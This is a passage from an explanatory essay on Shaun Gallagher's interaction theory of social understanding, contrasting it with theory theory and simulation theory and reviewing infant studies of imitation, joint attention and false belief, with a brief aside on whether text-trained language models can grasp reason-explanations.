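# Interaction theory: bodily engagement with others as the basis for explaining actions by reasons

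## How do theories disagree about the way people understand one another?

Interaction theory is a view in the philosophy of mind about how people understand each other. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, its author, holds that they do so mostly by perceiving and responding to one another's bodies in shared situations, and only occasionally by working out someone else's mental states. He developed it in opposition to two older accounts, theory theory and simulation theory, which treat working out others' mental states as central. Most philosophers and psychologists assumed some version of these accounts until the 2000s.

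In *Understanding Others*, Gallagher imagines that you are near a locked door and see a woman reach for a set of keys. You know at once that she means to open the door. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about how you know it. Gallagher says you learn it as much from the door, the keys, her posture and her expression as from anything you suppose about her mind.

### Reasons and mindreading

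You might explain why a woman reached for the keys by saying that she wanted to get inside and believed that one of them would open the door. This is a reason-explanation, which explains an action by the reason for which the person did it. The philosopher Daniel Hutto, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, follows a long tradition in taking a reason to involve at least a belief and a desire that fit together. Wanting to get inside and believing that it is Tuesday, for example, would not give her a reason to pick up the keys.

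In ordinary talk, people tend to explain or predict an action by mentioning only a belief or only a desire, and the listener supplies the other. If someone says that a man left a party because he believed the host had insulted him, the listener supplies the man's desire not to be insulted. If someone predicts that a woman will head for a cabin in the woods because she wants peace and quiet, the listener supplies her belief that the cabin is quiet. Hutto regards even the belief and desire together as a minimal explanation. A richer one would include the person's circumstances, emotions, character and history.

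Folk psychology is philosophers' term for the everyday practice of making sense of actions through beliefs, desires and other states of mind. Mindreading is a narrower notion. It means attributing hidden mental states to someone to explain or predict what they do. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a mindreader must at least represent an attitude (she believes something, or wants something), represent its content (what she believes or wants), and understand how such attitudes are connected.

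Mindreading, or attributing mental states to others, helps us explain and predict what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the local grocery store. If you attribute those states to Steve, you can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. Gallagher and Hutto accept that people explain actions by reasons and sometimes mindread to do so, but they reject the idea that most of our dealings with one another depend on mindreading.

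### Two accounts of mindreading

Theory theory is the view that we read minds by applying a body of general principles about them. At the locked door, you see the woman's arm move towards some keys, but you cannot see what caused the movement, because the cause is a state of her mind. On this view, you know principles such as that people who want something, and believe that a certain action will get it for them, tend to take that action if nothing stops them. You also know some ordinary facts about keys and doors. From all this you infer that she wants to get through the door and believes that the keys will open it. You can then use the same principles to predict that she will try one of the keys in the lock. Nobody sees beliefs and desires, but we posit them, much as physicists posit electrons, because they explain what we do see.

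None of this has to be conscious. Theory theorists disagree about where the principles come from. Many place them in a mental module, a mechanism with one job, which is innate in some versions of the theory. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her collaborators argue instead that each child constructs a theory of mind from evidence, much as a scientist would. A more recent group describes flexible models that the brain builds and adjusts, instead of a fixed list of laws.

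According to simulation theory, mindreading uses one's own mind as a model of another's. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the theory's modern form in separate papers in 1986. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move could consult a theory of how chess players decide, or she could imagine being in the opponent's position, with the opponent's aims and beliefs about the game, and see what she would decide. Her own mind already turns beliefs and desires into decisions, so she does not need a description of how minds do that.

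Alvin Goldman, the theory's best-known defender, breaks the process into three steps, which Gallagher quotes. At the locked door they come out like this:

1. You create in yourself pretend states meant to match the woman's. You imagine wanting to get in, and believing that these keys fit.
2. You feed those states into your own decision-making, which runs on them as if they were yours and produces a pretend decision to pick up the keys.
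3. You attribute that decision to her.

As described, simulation runs from beliefs and desires to a decision, which suits prediction. To explain a reach you have already seen, you would have to work backwards, trying different sets of pretend states until one produces the reach. You would need some idea of which states to try first, and this is one place where simulation might require a little theory. Several philosophers, including Goldman, have ended up with hybrid accounts that use both.

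### The Sally-Anne test

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from the false-belief test, in which participants say where someone with an outdated belief will look for an object. In the version called the Sally-Anne test, a child watches two puppets or two real children act out a short scene. Sally drops her marble into a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds tend to give the correct answer, the basket, while three-year-olds tend to say the box, where the marble actually is.

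The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble was, without considering what Sally believed. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the original study in 1983, using a puppet called Maxi and some chocolate, and no child between three and four passed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2001 review drew on 178 studies of this kind. Theory theorists usually take the results to show that children master the concept of belief, the last piece of a theory of mind, at around four.

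That reading calls for caution. Most of the children in these studies grew up in Western, industrialised countries, and research elsewhere, such as in Samoa, casts doubt on whether children pass the test at the same age everywhere. Nonverbal versions of the test have since produced signs that infants are sensitive to false beliefs, though researchers dispute what those signs mean.

Hutto has a different objection, which matters more for explaining actions by reasons. He grants that a child who passes the Sally-Anne test understands belief, but argues that understanding reasons takes more. You can ascribe beliefs by the simple rule that if a man sincerely asserts something, he believes it. You can also guess that he will eat yoghurt if you know he likes it. But neither is enough for you to know that he is eating yoghurt this morning because he wants to be healthy and believes that yoghurt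 will make him so. For that you have to see how the belief and the desire combine to produce the action. Hutto points to research in which five-year-olds, well past the usual age of passing, still failed to use what they knew about false beliefs to draw further conclusions about people's perspectives. If he is right, passing the test is weak evidence that a child, or anything else, grasps reasons.

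### What interaction theory denies

For all their quarrels, theory theory and simulation theory share three assumptions, Gallagher argues, and interaction theory starts by denying them.

Theory theory and simulation theory both assume that other people's minds are hidden. On this view, we can observe behaviour but not the mental states behind it, so we must work out those states by inference or simulation. Interaction theory denies that minds are generally hidden in this way. It holds that we can perceive much of what other people feel and intend in their movements, faces, voices and actions.

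Theory theory and simulation theory both assume that mindreading is our main way of understanding others. Gallagher collects some very strong statements of this view. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, for example, endorses the comparison that attributing mental states is to humans what echolocation is to bats. Goldman is more cautious and calls simulation the default method of mindreading. Interaction theory denies that mindreading is central and treats it as a specialised skill for occasions when ordinary understanding fails. When you walk into a shop, you can see who the cashier is and what she is doing, and that is normally enough for your purposes. If she is dancing on the counter, you may well wonder what is going on in her mind.

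Both theories also assume that we start as observers who watch another person and then try to explain what we saw. The Sally-Anne test builds in this assumption, since the child never interacts with Sally. Interaction theory holds that we usually understand people while doing things with them, and that detached observation is a special case. Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, points out that the three-year-old who fails this test has no trouble interacting with the experimenter. She follows nods that direct her attention, hears from the tone of voice that she is being asked a question, and takes a pause as her turn to speak.

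The charge fits some opponents better than others. *Enactivism and Social Cognition* mentions Gordon as an exception. His "radical simulation" involves no inference from oneself to the other person, no introspection, and no prior grasp of the concepts of the states ascribed, so it differs considerably from Goldman's three steps. The child's ease with the experimenter also does not prove that she is not mindreading. A theory theorist can reply that she is reading the experimenter's wishes, which even two-year-olds can do to some extent, and that only beliefs still give her trouble.

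Gallagher also appeals to experience. He says that if we attend carefully to our everyday encounters, we do not find ourselves constantly explaining and predicting people or trying to get inside their heads. This description seems right, but, as Gallagher recognises, it counts only against versions of the two theories on which we theorise or simulate consciously. Someone who thinks that the inference at the locked door happens unconsciously, in a fraction of a second, can accept his description of what it is like to stand there. So experience cannot settle the matter, and interaction theory needs evidence about how the understanding comes about. Gallagher also allows that behaviour is often ambiguous, that people conceal things, and that we do sometimes theorise or simulate. He claims only that such cases are rare, but gives no figures to support this.

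### Where the view came from, and its three layers

The theory begins with Gallagher's (2001) paper *The practice of mind*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Gallagher objected that researchers had drawn conclusions about how people interact from experiments on how they observe. He took his alternative from the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen, who in the 1970s had studied the exchanges of looks, sounds and movements between infants and their caregivers. Trevarthen called the abilities involved primary intersubjectivity. Gallagher argued that they remain the primary way people understand one another face to face, even in adult life, rather than being only a preliminary to a theory of mind that the child acquires later.

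His other source was phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that starts by carefully describing experience. Max Scheler, writing in the 1920s, held that we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in their laughter. Maurice Merleau-Ponty later made the living body central to his account of how we perceive the world and each other.

Interaction theory describes three layers of social understanding. Primary intersubjectivity, which is perceiving and responding to another's expressions, movements and voice, is present from early infancy. On Gallagher's account, infants follow another person's head movements and gaze by two months. Secondary intersubjectivity begins at around nine to twelve months, when infant and adult start to attend to the same things together. Gallagher, in *Joint attention, joint action, and participatory sense making*, describes this joint attention as a bridge,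 because the child needs the face-to-face abilities to enter such situations and then learns in them from how other people use things. We can call these two layers the embodied base. The third layer is narrative competence, the ability to follow and tell stories that connect what people do with their circumstances, history and reasons. Children gain this ability at around three to four years.

A four-month-old baby doesn't understand keys, but she may well respond to the impatience in the woman's voice as she looks for them. A child of eighteen months who has watched people use keys can see why the woman is reaching for them. Only an older child who is used to stories can understand that the woman has come back for the present she left on the kitchen table and is hurrying because she believes the party has already started.

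Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis says that children normally learn to explain actions by reasons through engaging with stories, with adult support. In *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice* (2008), Hutto and Gallagher combined this hypothesis with interaction theory and argued that theory theory and simulation theory explain neither our ordinary engagement with others nor the true basis of folk psychology. In *Inference or interaction* (2008), Gallagher maintains that the capacities children develop earlier remain the everyday basis of understanding others in adulthood.

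### A system that learns from text

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns probabilities to what might come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal settings to improve its predictions. They usually then train it further to answer people helpfully.

A language model's exposure to the three layers is very uneven. Written language, from novels to court judgments to gossip on internet forums, is full of stories about people acting for reasons and of explicit reason-explanations. A language model therefore has more of the training material Hutto describes than any child. But a model trained only on text has never exchanged looks with anyone or followed a pointing finger to a set of keys. It has descriptions of these things, which people with bodies wrote for readers who could fill in the rest.

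On the layered picture this should matter, because children already understand a good deal about other people when they encounter stories, and the stories build on that understanding. If a language model nevertheless explains actions by reasons, and does it well, the ability may not require the embodied base. Or perhaps the base leaves enough of a trace in what people write for a model to recover what the ability requires. The model may also be producing the right sentences without the understanding they express in a human speaker. The order in which children acquire the layers does not decide between these possibilities. Most babies crawl before they walk, for example, but some walk without ever crawling. Hutto's claim is about how people normally acquire the ability, so it leaves open whether the ability can be acquired another way.

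## What do infants understand about other people before they learn from stories?

By the time children can follow a story, they have had years of practice with other people. According to interaction theory, this practice already gives them a good deal of understanding. Many psychologists go further and say that by the middle of the second year, or even sooner, infants keep track of what other people believe. If they are right, children read minds well before they can learn anything from a story, which is a problem for interaction theory.

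### Face-to-face exchange

Trevarthen filmed mothers talking to their babies and studied the films closely. By about two months, a baby will look at its mother's face, smile, coo and move its lips and hands, and then often go quiet while she answers. Trevarthen considered these exchanges conversations without words, and they are the simplest form of primary intersubjectivity.

When a mother and baby seem to take turns on film, the mother may be creating the pattern alone by fitting her remarks into the gaps in whatever the baby happens to do. In a study published in 1985, Lynne Murray and Trevarthen tested whether the baby also contributes. Mother and baby sat apart and saw each other's faces over a live video link. The experimenters then replaced the mother's live image with a recording of her from a few minutes earlier. She was as warm and lively as before, but she was no longer responding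 to the baby. The babies looked away from her more and seemed puzzled or distressed.

Murray and Trevarthen tested only four babies in this way, aged between six and twelve weeks. The recording came after the live exchange, so the babies may have been getting tired. Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian repeated the test with two-month-olds in 1998 and found no difference in how the babies responded to live and recorded mothers. A year later Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues controlled for tiredness by switching from live to recorded and back without a visible break. The two-month-olds looked at their mothers less during the recording and more again when the live image returned, which tired babies would not do.

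Later studies also disagreed. Ann Bigelow and Diane DeCoste found that infants could tell a responsive mother from a recorded one at four and six months, but not at two, while Kjell Morten Stormark and Hanne Braarud reported the effect in babies between two and four months old. Infants can probably tell the difference by about four months, but it is still unclear whether they can at two months.

A baby could tell a live person from a recording without understanding people. If you tie a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile, the baby soon learns to kick to make it move, and notices when kicking stops working. Likewise, a baby may turn away from the recording because its actions no longer affect what it sees.

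Evidence about voices is firmer. In most cultures adults talk to babies in a high-pitched, melodic way, and babies prefer this to ordinary adult speech. The ManyBabies consortium tested this preference by running the same experiment in 67 laboratories. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference held up overall, though a handful of laboratories found the opposite. The preference was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings, so experience shapes it early.

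Gallagher adds a series of perceptual abilities that appear over the first year. Between five and seven months, infants can match the emotion in a voice to the emotion in a face. By ten or eleven months, they can tell where one action ends and another begins. Gallagher relies in part on a study by Dare Baldwin and colleagues, in which infants watched a film of everyday actions in a kitchen and then saw it again with pauses. They looked longer when a pause interrupted an action than when it came at the end of one. Gallagher describes these abilities as perceiving intentions without mindreading. The experiments show that infants divide up behaviour in a useful way, but a psychologist who thinks infants infer goals would have predicted the same results.

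### Do newborns imitate?

The most famous and most disputed evidence for primary intersubjectivity comes from a 1977 paper in which Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies between 12 and 21 days old copy what adults do with their faces. In one experiment, six babies watched an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, stick out his tongue and move his fingers. Judges who did not know what each baby had seen scored films of the babies, and found that the babies made each gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing the others. In a second experiment, twelve babies had a dummy in their mouths while they watched, so they had to delay their response until the adult had finished.

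To copy someone sticking out their tongue, a baby has to match what it sees to a part of its own body that it has never seen. Gallagher took such copying as a sign that people are born with a working link between how other bodies look and how their own feels. On this view, people don't need to learn or infer that others are like them.

Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2016. They showed 106 babies eleven displays at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Nine were gestures, facial expressions or sounds made by an adult, and two were movements of objects. The babies did not reliably copy any of them. They stuck out their tongues when an adult did, but about as often in response to other displays. Earlier, smaller studies could have mistaken this for imitation because they compared tongue protrusion with only a few other displays. When the team made the same kind of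 comparison with selected displays from their own data, the babies appeared to imitate.

Meltzoff and several colleagues replied that the procedure was badly suited to newborns and that the same data, properly analysed, did show imitation of tongue protrusion. Oostenbroek's team rejected the reanalysis. Even if the effect is real, tongue protrusion is weaker evidence of imitation than the other gestures would be. Susan Jones had found that young babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music, which suggests that they do it when something interests them.

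In 2021, Jacqueline Davis and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2016 study, published an analysis combining 336 results from 26 articles. The average effect was fairly large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Results varied a great deal, and none of the thirteen features of method they examined could explain why, but the research group that ran a study predicted its result. Davis and colleagues suggest that some groups may know how to bring out a real ability, or that researchers' flexible choices in collecting and analysing data may have created the appearance of an effect.

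Interaction theory can do without newborn imitation, but Gallagher would have to give up the claim that the link between one's own body and other people's is present at birth. The theory could still draw on the exchanges of the first months, the preference for certain voices and the later sensitivity to expression, because none of the evidence for them involves copying. Newborns also prefer to look at faces, and *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that they follow gaze in a rudimentary way.

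The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that babies learn to imitate, partly because adults spend so much time imitating them. When an adult smiles back at a smiling baby, the baby can learn to connect the feeling of smiling with the look of a smile. If Heyes is right, imitation grows out of face-to-face interaction, which suits interaction theory.

### Shared attention to objects

Trevarthen and Penelope Hubley introduced the idea of secondary intersubjectivity in 1978, based on films of one girl, Tracy, with her mother during Tracy's first year. For months Tracy played with her mother or with a toy, but rarely with both at once. At about forty weeks she began to look up at her mother while handling objects, and to follow her mother's suggestions about what to do with them.

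Larger studies support the general picture. In a study published in 1998, Malinda Carpenter, Katherine Nagell and Michael Tomasello saw 24 infants every month between nine and fifteen months of age. Most of the infants first checked an adult's face while they both played with something close by. They then followed the adult's gaze and pointing to things further away, and later directed the adult's attention themselves. Gallagher describes the child as looking back and forth between the other person's eyes and the object to make sure they are both still attending to the same thing.

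Infants seem to look at an adult's face when they cannot tell what the adult's action is for. Wendy Phillips, Simon Baron-Cohen and Michael Rutter tested this in 1992 with infants between nine and eighteen months old. An adult offered a toy and then pulled it back as the infant reached, or covered the infant's hands in the middle of a game. The infants nearly always looked straight up at the adult's eyes. They looked up much less often when the adult simply handed over the toy.

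Pointing is harder to explain as a way of getting something. In a 2004 study, Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues had 75 twelve-month-olds point at puppets that popped up behind a screen. The adult either looked back and forth between the puppet and the infant while talking happily about it, or looked only at the puppet, only at the infant, or at neither. Infants whose adult shared their interest in this way went on pointing at new puppets. The others pointed on fewer occasions and tended to repeat the gesture while the same puppet was in view, as if it had not worked. An infant who only wanted to see a puppet, or only wanted a smile, should not have needed the adult to attend to both the puppet and the infant.

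Some of what looks like sharing attention may begin when infants learn that good things appear where adults are looking. Valerie Corkum and Chris Moore taught infants of eight or nine months to follow an adult's head turns by rewarding them with an interesting toy to look at. Such learning could explain why infants follow a gaze, but not why twelve-month-olds care whether the adult is looking at them as well as at the puppet.

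A 1995 experiment by Meltzoff bears more directly on what infants understand about another person's purposes. He showed five simple toys to four groups of ten 18-month-olds. One toy was a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard. One group saw an adult pull it apart, while another saw him pull, lose his grip and never succeed. Of the two comparison groups, one saw no demonstration and the other saw the adult handle the toys in an unrelated way. Children who had seen only failures completed about four of the five actions, as many as those who had seen the actions done successfully. Children in the comparison groups completed only one or two.

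In Gallagher's description of this research, the child sees an adult who appears frustrated, picks up the toy and shows him how it works. But in the 1995 experiment, the adult took care to show no frustration. This makes the result more impressive, because the children had only the movement and the toy to go on. In a second experiment, with 60 children, Meltzoff used a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off the dumbbell as the hands had. Only 10 per cent of the children who watched the device pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60 per cent of those who watched a person.

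In 2002, Chi-Tai Huang, Heyes and Tony Charman pointed out a weakness in this seemingly good evidence that 18-month-olds see what a person is trying to do. A failed attempt also draws attention to the parts of the toy that matter, and the children in their experiments completed many of the same actions after seeing those parts move or come close together, without seeing a failed attempt. The children may therefore have worked out much of what to do from the toys themselves. Gallagher can accept some of this, since he thinks we understand actions through the objects they involve. But to the extent that the toy alone suggests the action, the child has not understood anything about the adult.

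### Tracking what another person has seen

Once infants and adults share attention, they also build up a history of what they have and have not seen together. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment in which an adult excitedly asked infants for one of three toys. The infants knew all three equally well, but one was new to the adult. Twelve-month-olds tended to give her that one. In another experiment, one toy was new to the infant and a different one was new to the adult. When the adult asked for a toy, 13-month-olds picked the one new to them, while 19-month-olds picked the one new to her. Infants show a similar ability when they point. Dolan (2024), in *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds*, describes research in which infants pointed in ways that gave their partner information the partner lacked.

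Understanding that someone has a false belief takes more than understanding that she has missed something. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon made the landmark claim in 2005 that infants can understand false beliefs. They measured how long 56 infants of 15 months looked at a scene, assuming that infants look longer at what they do not expect. A woman hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, and on the next trials reached into that box. In one version, the toy then moved to a yellow box while she could not see it. When she came back, infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy really was. In another version, she watched the toy go into the yellow box but missed its return to the green one, and infants looked longer if she reached into the green box. In both versions, infants looked longer when she did not reach where she should have believed the toy was.

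If these infants were attributing false beliefs, that counts against the layered order. Infants of 15 months have been sharing attention for only a few months, so an ability to read beliefs might already have been present, in some form, when they started. What Gallagher calls the embodied base might even depend on mindreading. Hutto's account would also face a problem, because an infant who expects the woman to reach into the green box must combine her wish for the toy with her belief about where it is, and that is already a reason in his sense. He could reply that children still need stories to ask for reasons and give them, but stories would then mostly teach them to talk about something they already understood.

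In a 2009 study by David Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, a man put a toy in one of two boxes, and a second adult moved it to the other while he either watched or was out of the room. He then struggled to open the original box. Eighteen-month-olds who knew he had watched the switch tended to help him open that box, presumably because they inferred that he wanted something other than the toy. Those who knew he had missed the switch tended to go to the other box, where the toy was. This is the kind of evidence interaction theory prefers, because the children took part in the situation and responded to the man's aim as well as his movements, but it seems to support the theory's opponents.

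A more recent study, *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), showed 118 toddlers aged 15 months a character who wanted one of two toys, each in its own box, while two others looked on. The toys were switched while the character was away. One onlooker then opened the box that now held the desired toy, and the other opened the box that had held it before. The toddlers' evaluations of the onlookers depended on whether the onlookers had seen the switch, and therefore on what each could have been trying to do. The method assumes that toddlers prefer helpful characters, which there is some reason to doubt. McMillan and colleagues report that a ManyBabies study across 37 laboratories did not find this preference in infants, even though it used a method that had worked before.

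### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Scott and Baillargeon (2017), in *Early False-Belief Understanding*, argue that results like these show that children understand false beliefs in the first years of life, long before they pass the Sally-Anne test. By then, more than 30 published papers had reported positive findings in children between six months and three years old. But Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, count 15 publications that used looking time as Onishi and Baillargeon had, and note that 11 of them came from Baillargeon and her former students. Independent groups had mostly failed to repeat the result, and many of their failures had gone unpublished.

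Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate blamed changes in procedure for the failed replications. For example, if the woman puts the toy in different boxes during the opening trials, infants may never form a clear idea of what she is after. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that some of the successful studies had made similar changes, and that nobody had said beforehand which changes would matter. Baillargeon and her co-authors reanalysed one failed replication using only the first ten seconds of the test, and found signs that infants were tracking the false belief. The replicators did the same for the condition in which the person's belief was true, where children should also look longer at the unexpected reach, and found that 14 of 26 did, which is about what chance would produce.

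Buttelmann's helping study has replicated a little better. In several repetitions, children responded differently depending on whether the adult had seen the switch, but they did not choose the predicted box more often than chance in either case. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues point out that a child could produce that pattern by distinguishing people who know where the toy is from people who do not, without understanding false belief. They also report that the original study lost 40 or 54 per cent of the children, depending on whom you count. Another problem is that the two conditions differ in what the adult seems to want as well as in what he believes.

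A different method, which tracks where children look in anticipation of an action, has done worst in replications. In 2007 Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked towards the place where someone with a false belief was about to reach. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate this in two samples, of 48 and 78 children. Southgate and Csibra then joined a further attempt, with the original films and 160 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, found that only about half the children looked to the right place, even when they did not need to consider a false belief to do so. The films did not get children to anticipate actions, so the task could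 not show what they knew about belief.

Some studies with older children have succeeded. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues tested 81 children in a repeat of an older study of anticipatory looking and got the original result. But the children were 40 months old on average, and most children that age have heard plenty of stories. Kaltefleiter (2022) tested 185 children at ages two, three and four and found mixed evidence.

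### The many-laboratory study

The largest test so far, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), started with something simpler than false belief. It tested whether where people look shows that they distinguish a character who knows where something is from one who does not. The team, which included Baillargeon and several of her critics, collected usable data from 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, in 37 laboratories, and from 703 adults in 34.

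Zimmer, one of the researchers, includes the full study in her doctoral dissertation. Participants watched cartoons in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out on the left or the right, and hides in a box on that side. The bear follows it into the tunnel. While the bear is out of sight, an eye-tracker records which exit the participant is watching. After four rounds, the mouse moves from one box to the other before the bear enters the tunnel. The bear either sees the move or is away and misses it. A participant who tracks what the bear has seen should look at the exit on the mouse's side when the bear knows where the mouse is, and look there less when it doesn't.

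Adults did this, spending about 58 per cent of their looking time on the mouse's side when the bear had seen the move and about 38 per cent when it hadn't. Toddlers favoured the mouse's side in both cases, but more strongly when the bear didn't know where the mouse was (about 66 per cent, against 56 per cent when it did). They had anticipated the bear's movements well enough in the opening rounds, so the problem that undermined the 2007 films does not explain this result.

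Nobody predicted the toddlers' result or has a good explanation for it. Perhaps they had too much to watch. When the mouse changed boxes, adults often glanced back and forth between it and the watching bear, but toddlers did so much less. The team also considers that toddlers may have realised the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a hint so that the game could go on. The data don't directly support this idea or rule it out.

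The researchers had warned beforehand that a negative result would not prove that toddlers fail to notice ignorance. Their films were more complicated than a test of ignorance needs to be, because they were built to match a later test of false belief. And infants in the toy-giving experiments seem to notice ignorance at 12 or 19 months. Still, a well-designed study with more than 500 toddlers found no evidence in their gaze that they distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which makes it hard to put much trust in small studies that use toddlers' gaze to show that they understand false beliefs. The team left the false-belief test for later, and McMillan and colleagues had no result from it to report when they reviewed the project's first decade in June 2026.

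### What might the infants be doing?

Scott and Baillargeon argue that infants understand belief much as older children do, and that the Sally-Anne test hides this because it is too demanding. A child has to understand a question and choose an answer while resisting the urge to pick the marble's real location. These demands would explain the gap of two or three years between the infant results and success on the spoken test. If Scott and Baillargeon are right, we might expect a child who does well on one infant test to do well on another. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four such tests and found no consistent relation between them. This is some evidence against the view, but weaker than it seems, because McMillan and colleagues report that many infant measures give barely consistent results when repeated with the same infant. Unreliable measures will not correlate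 with each other even if they depend on the same ability.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that people have two systems for keeping track of beliefs. One is flexible but slow, and develops with language. The other is quick and already at work in infants, but limited. It stores a link between a person, an object and the place where that person last encountered it, and uses this link to predict that the person will act as if the object were still there. They call this "registering". *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that this system should be recognizable because it fails when a belief has to connect with other mental states or is about something subtler than location.

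Scott and Baillargeon tried to test such a case in 2009 with toy penguins. One penguin came apart into two pieces and the other did not. A woman always hid her key in the one that came apart, while it was in pieces. While she was away, someone put it together, so that it looked just like the other, and left it in plain view, with the solid penguin under a cover. She should think that the penguin in view was the solid one and that hers was under the cover. Eighteen-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the one in view. Her belief is about which object is which, so registering should not be enough to track it. But Jason Low and Katheryn Edwards later asked adults to explain the same scenes. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues report that even the adults who thought the reach under the cover made sense did not explain it by saying that she had confused the two penguins. If adults do not see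 the scene in that way, it is hard to be confident that infants do.

Heyes thinks that infants may not be tracking anything mental. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes her idea of "submentalizing", in which general processes of attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mindreading. In Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, for example, infants might look longer at one reach because its colours and movements are less like what they remember of the earlier scenes. In a replication that replaced the woman with a toy crane, infants looked longer at the same events, although adults did not attribute beliefs to the crane. This supports Heyes, but infants may attribute minds to more things than adults do. Her account has more trouble with the helping study, because an unfamiliar combination of colours might hold a child's gaze but would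 not help the child decide which box to open.

Another possibility is that infants remember the scene as the other person saw it. Tebbe and colleagues call this an altercentric error, and tested for it by measuring infants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them. The infants saw an object move from one hiding place to another, while a woman either saw the move or missed it, and then saw the object reappear. When the woman had missed the move, the 97 nine-month-olds seemed to expect the object in the old place, where she had last seen it, while the 79 infants of 18 months expected it where it really was. A nine-month-old who makes this error could seem to understand that someone else has a false belief when the infant is simply wrong about where the object is. Yet the infants who made the error were no better at anticipating where the woman would reach, and the error cannot explain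 the helping study because it had disappeared by 18 months.

Tebbe and colleagues found that what very young infants remember depends on whom they were watching with. The finding needs to be replicated, but it is interesting for interaction theory because it suggests that these infants do not begin with a private view of the world and then work out someone else's.

Gallagher responds that infants perceive the woman's action in its context. He says they see what she intends to do, and notice when her behaviour conflicts with what they know about the situation, including who has seen what. He sees no need to appeal to hidden beliefs. The difficulty is in how infants know who has seen what. Suppose someone moves the keys from a hook to a drawer while the woman is outside. When she comes back and reaches for the hook, she may look the same as she would if the keys were still there. You can tell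 she is mistaken only if you know what happened earlier. An infant who expects her to reach for the hook must therefore keep some record of what she saw and use it to predict what she will do.

Gallagher can say that perception draws on memory, as it does when you see that a friend has had a haircut. But this makes his account very hard to distinguish from Apperly and Butterfill's, in which infants store a link between a person, an object and a place. They call this a minimal form of mindreading rather than perception, and no experiment so far distinguishes between the two accounts. Gallagher may be right, but the infant results don't support his description over theirs.

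Hutto's version is clearer about what infants lack. He holds that infants can respond to another person's attitude towards something without attributing that attitude to her. An infant can treat the woman as someone who is after the keys and intent on the hook, much as you can keep away from an angry dog without forming a theory of what it thinks. Attributing a belief to her requires understanding that she takes something to be true that may be false, and Hutto thinks children need language for this. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) reach a similar view within psychology, but they argue that infants and toddlers already grasp beliefs in a practical way, by responding to a misinformed person they are dealing with. In their view, children cannot step back and judge that the person is wrong until preschool age.

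If that is right, children should do better when they are involved than when they are watching. The toy-giving experiments fit this, as does toddlers' poor performance when watching the bear and the mouse. Other results do not fit well. Onishi and Baillargeon's infants were only watching, and when Dörrenberg and colleagues gave two-year-olds a task that involved communicating with someone, it did not replicate either. There is also some evidence that early interaction is linked to later understanding. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* reports, from a study of 45 infants, that how they attended to intentional actions at 10 to 12 months predicted how well they understood false beliefs at age four, and that their experience of interacting with their parents predicted that early attention. We would expect this if later understanding builds on the embodied base, but also if a single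 capacity for mindreading matures slowly and benefits from social interaction.

A better test of Hutto's view would measure whether infants can connect someone's false belief with anything besides where that person will reach next. An infant who attributes a false belief to the woman at the hook should expect her to be surprised when the keys are not there. Rose Scott reported in 2017 that 20-month-olds expect a mistaken person to show surprise. If many laboratories repeated that result, both Hutto and the defenders of a minimal system would have to explain how infants who only respond to attitudes, or only register where people last saw things, also expect the right emotion.

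## Can we see what another person feels or intends?

Gallagher's reading of the infant experiments depends on his claim that people of all ages often simply see what someone feels or is trying to do. Philosophers call this direct perception. If adults can do it, infants might also understand a good deal about other people without inferring anything. But if adults infer feelings and intentions too quickly to notice, people may be mindreading at every age.

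### What the claim says

Lavelle (2012), in *Theory-Theory and the Direct Perception of Mental States*, quotes Gallagher's explanation that perception is "direct" when nothing, such as an inference, is added to it. When Gallagher looks at his car, he sees at once that it is his. If he found it as a heap of metal after an accident, he might have to piece together a few clues before he recognized it, and his knowledge that it was his would then not be direct.

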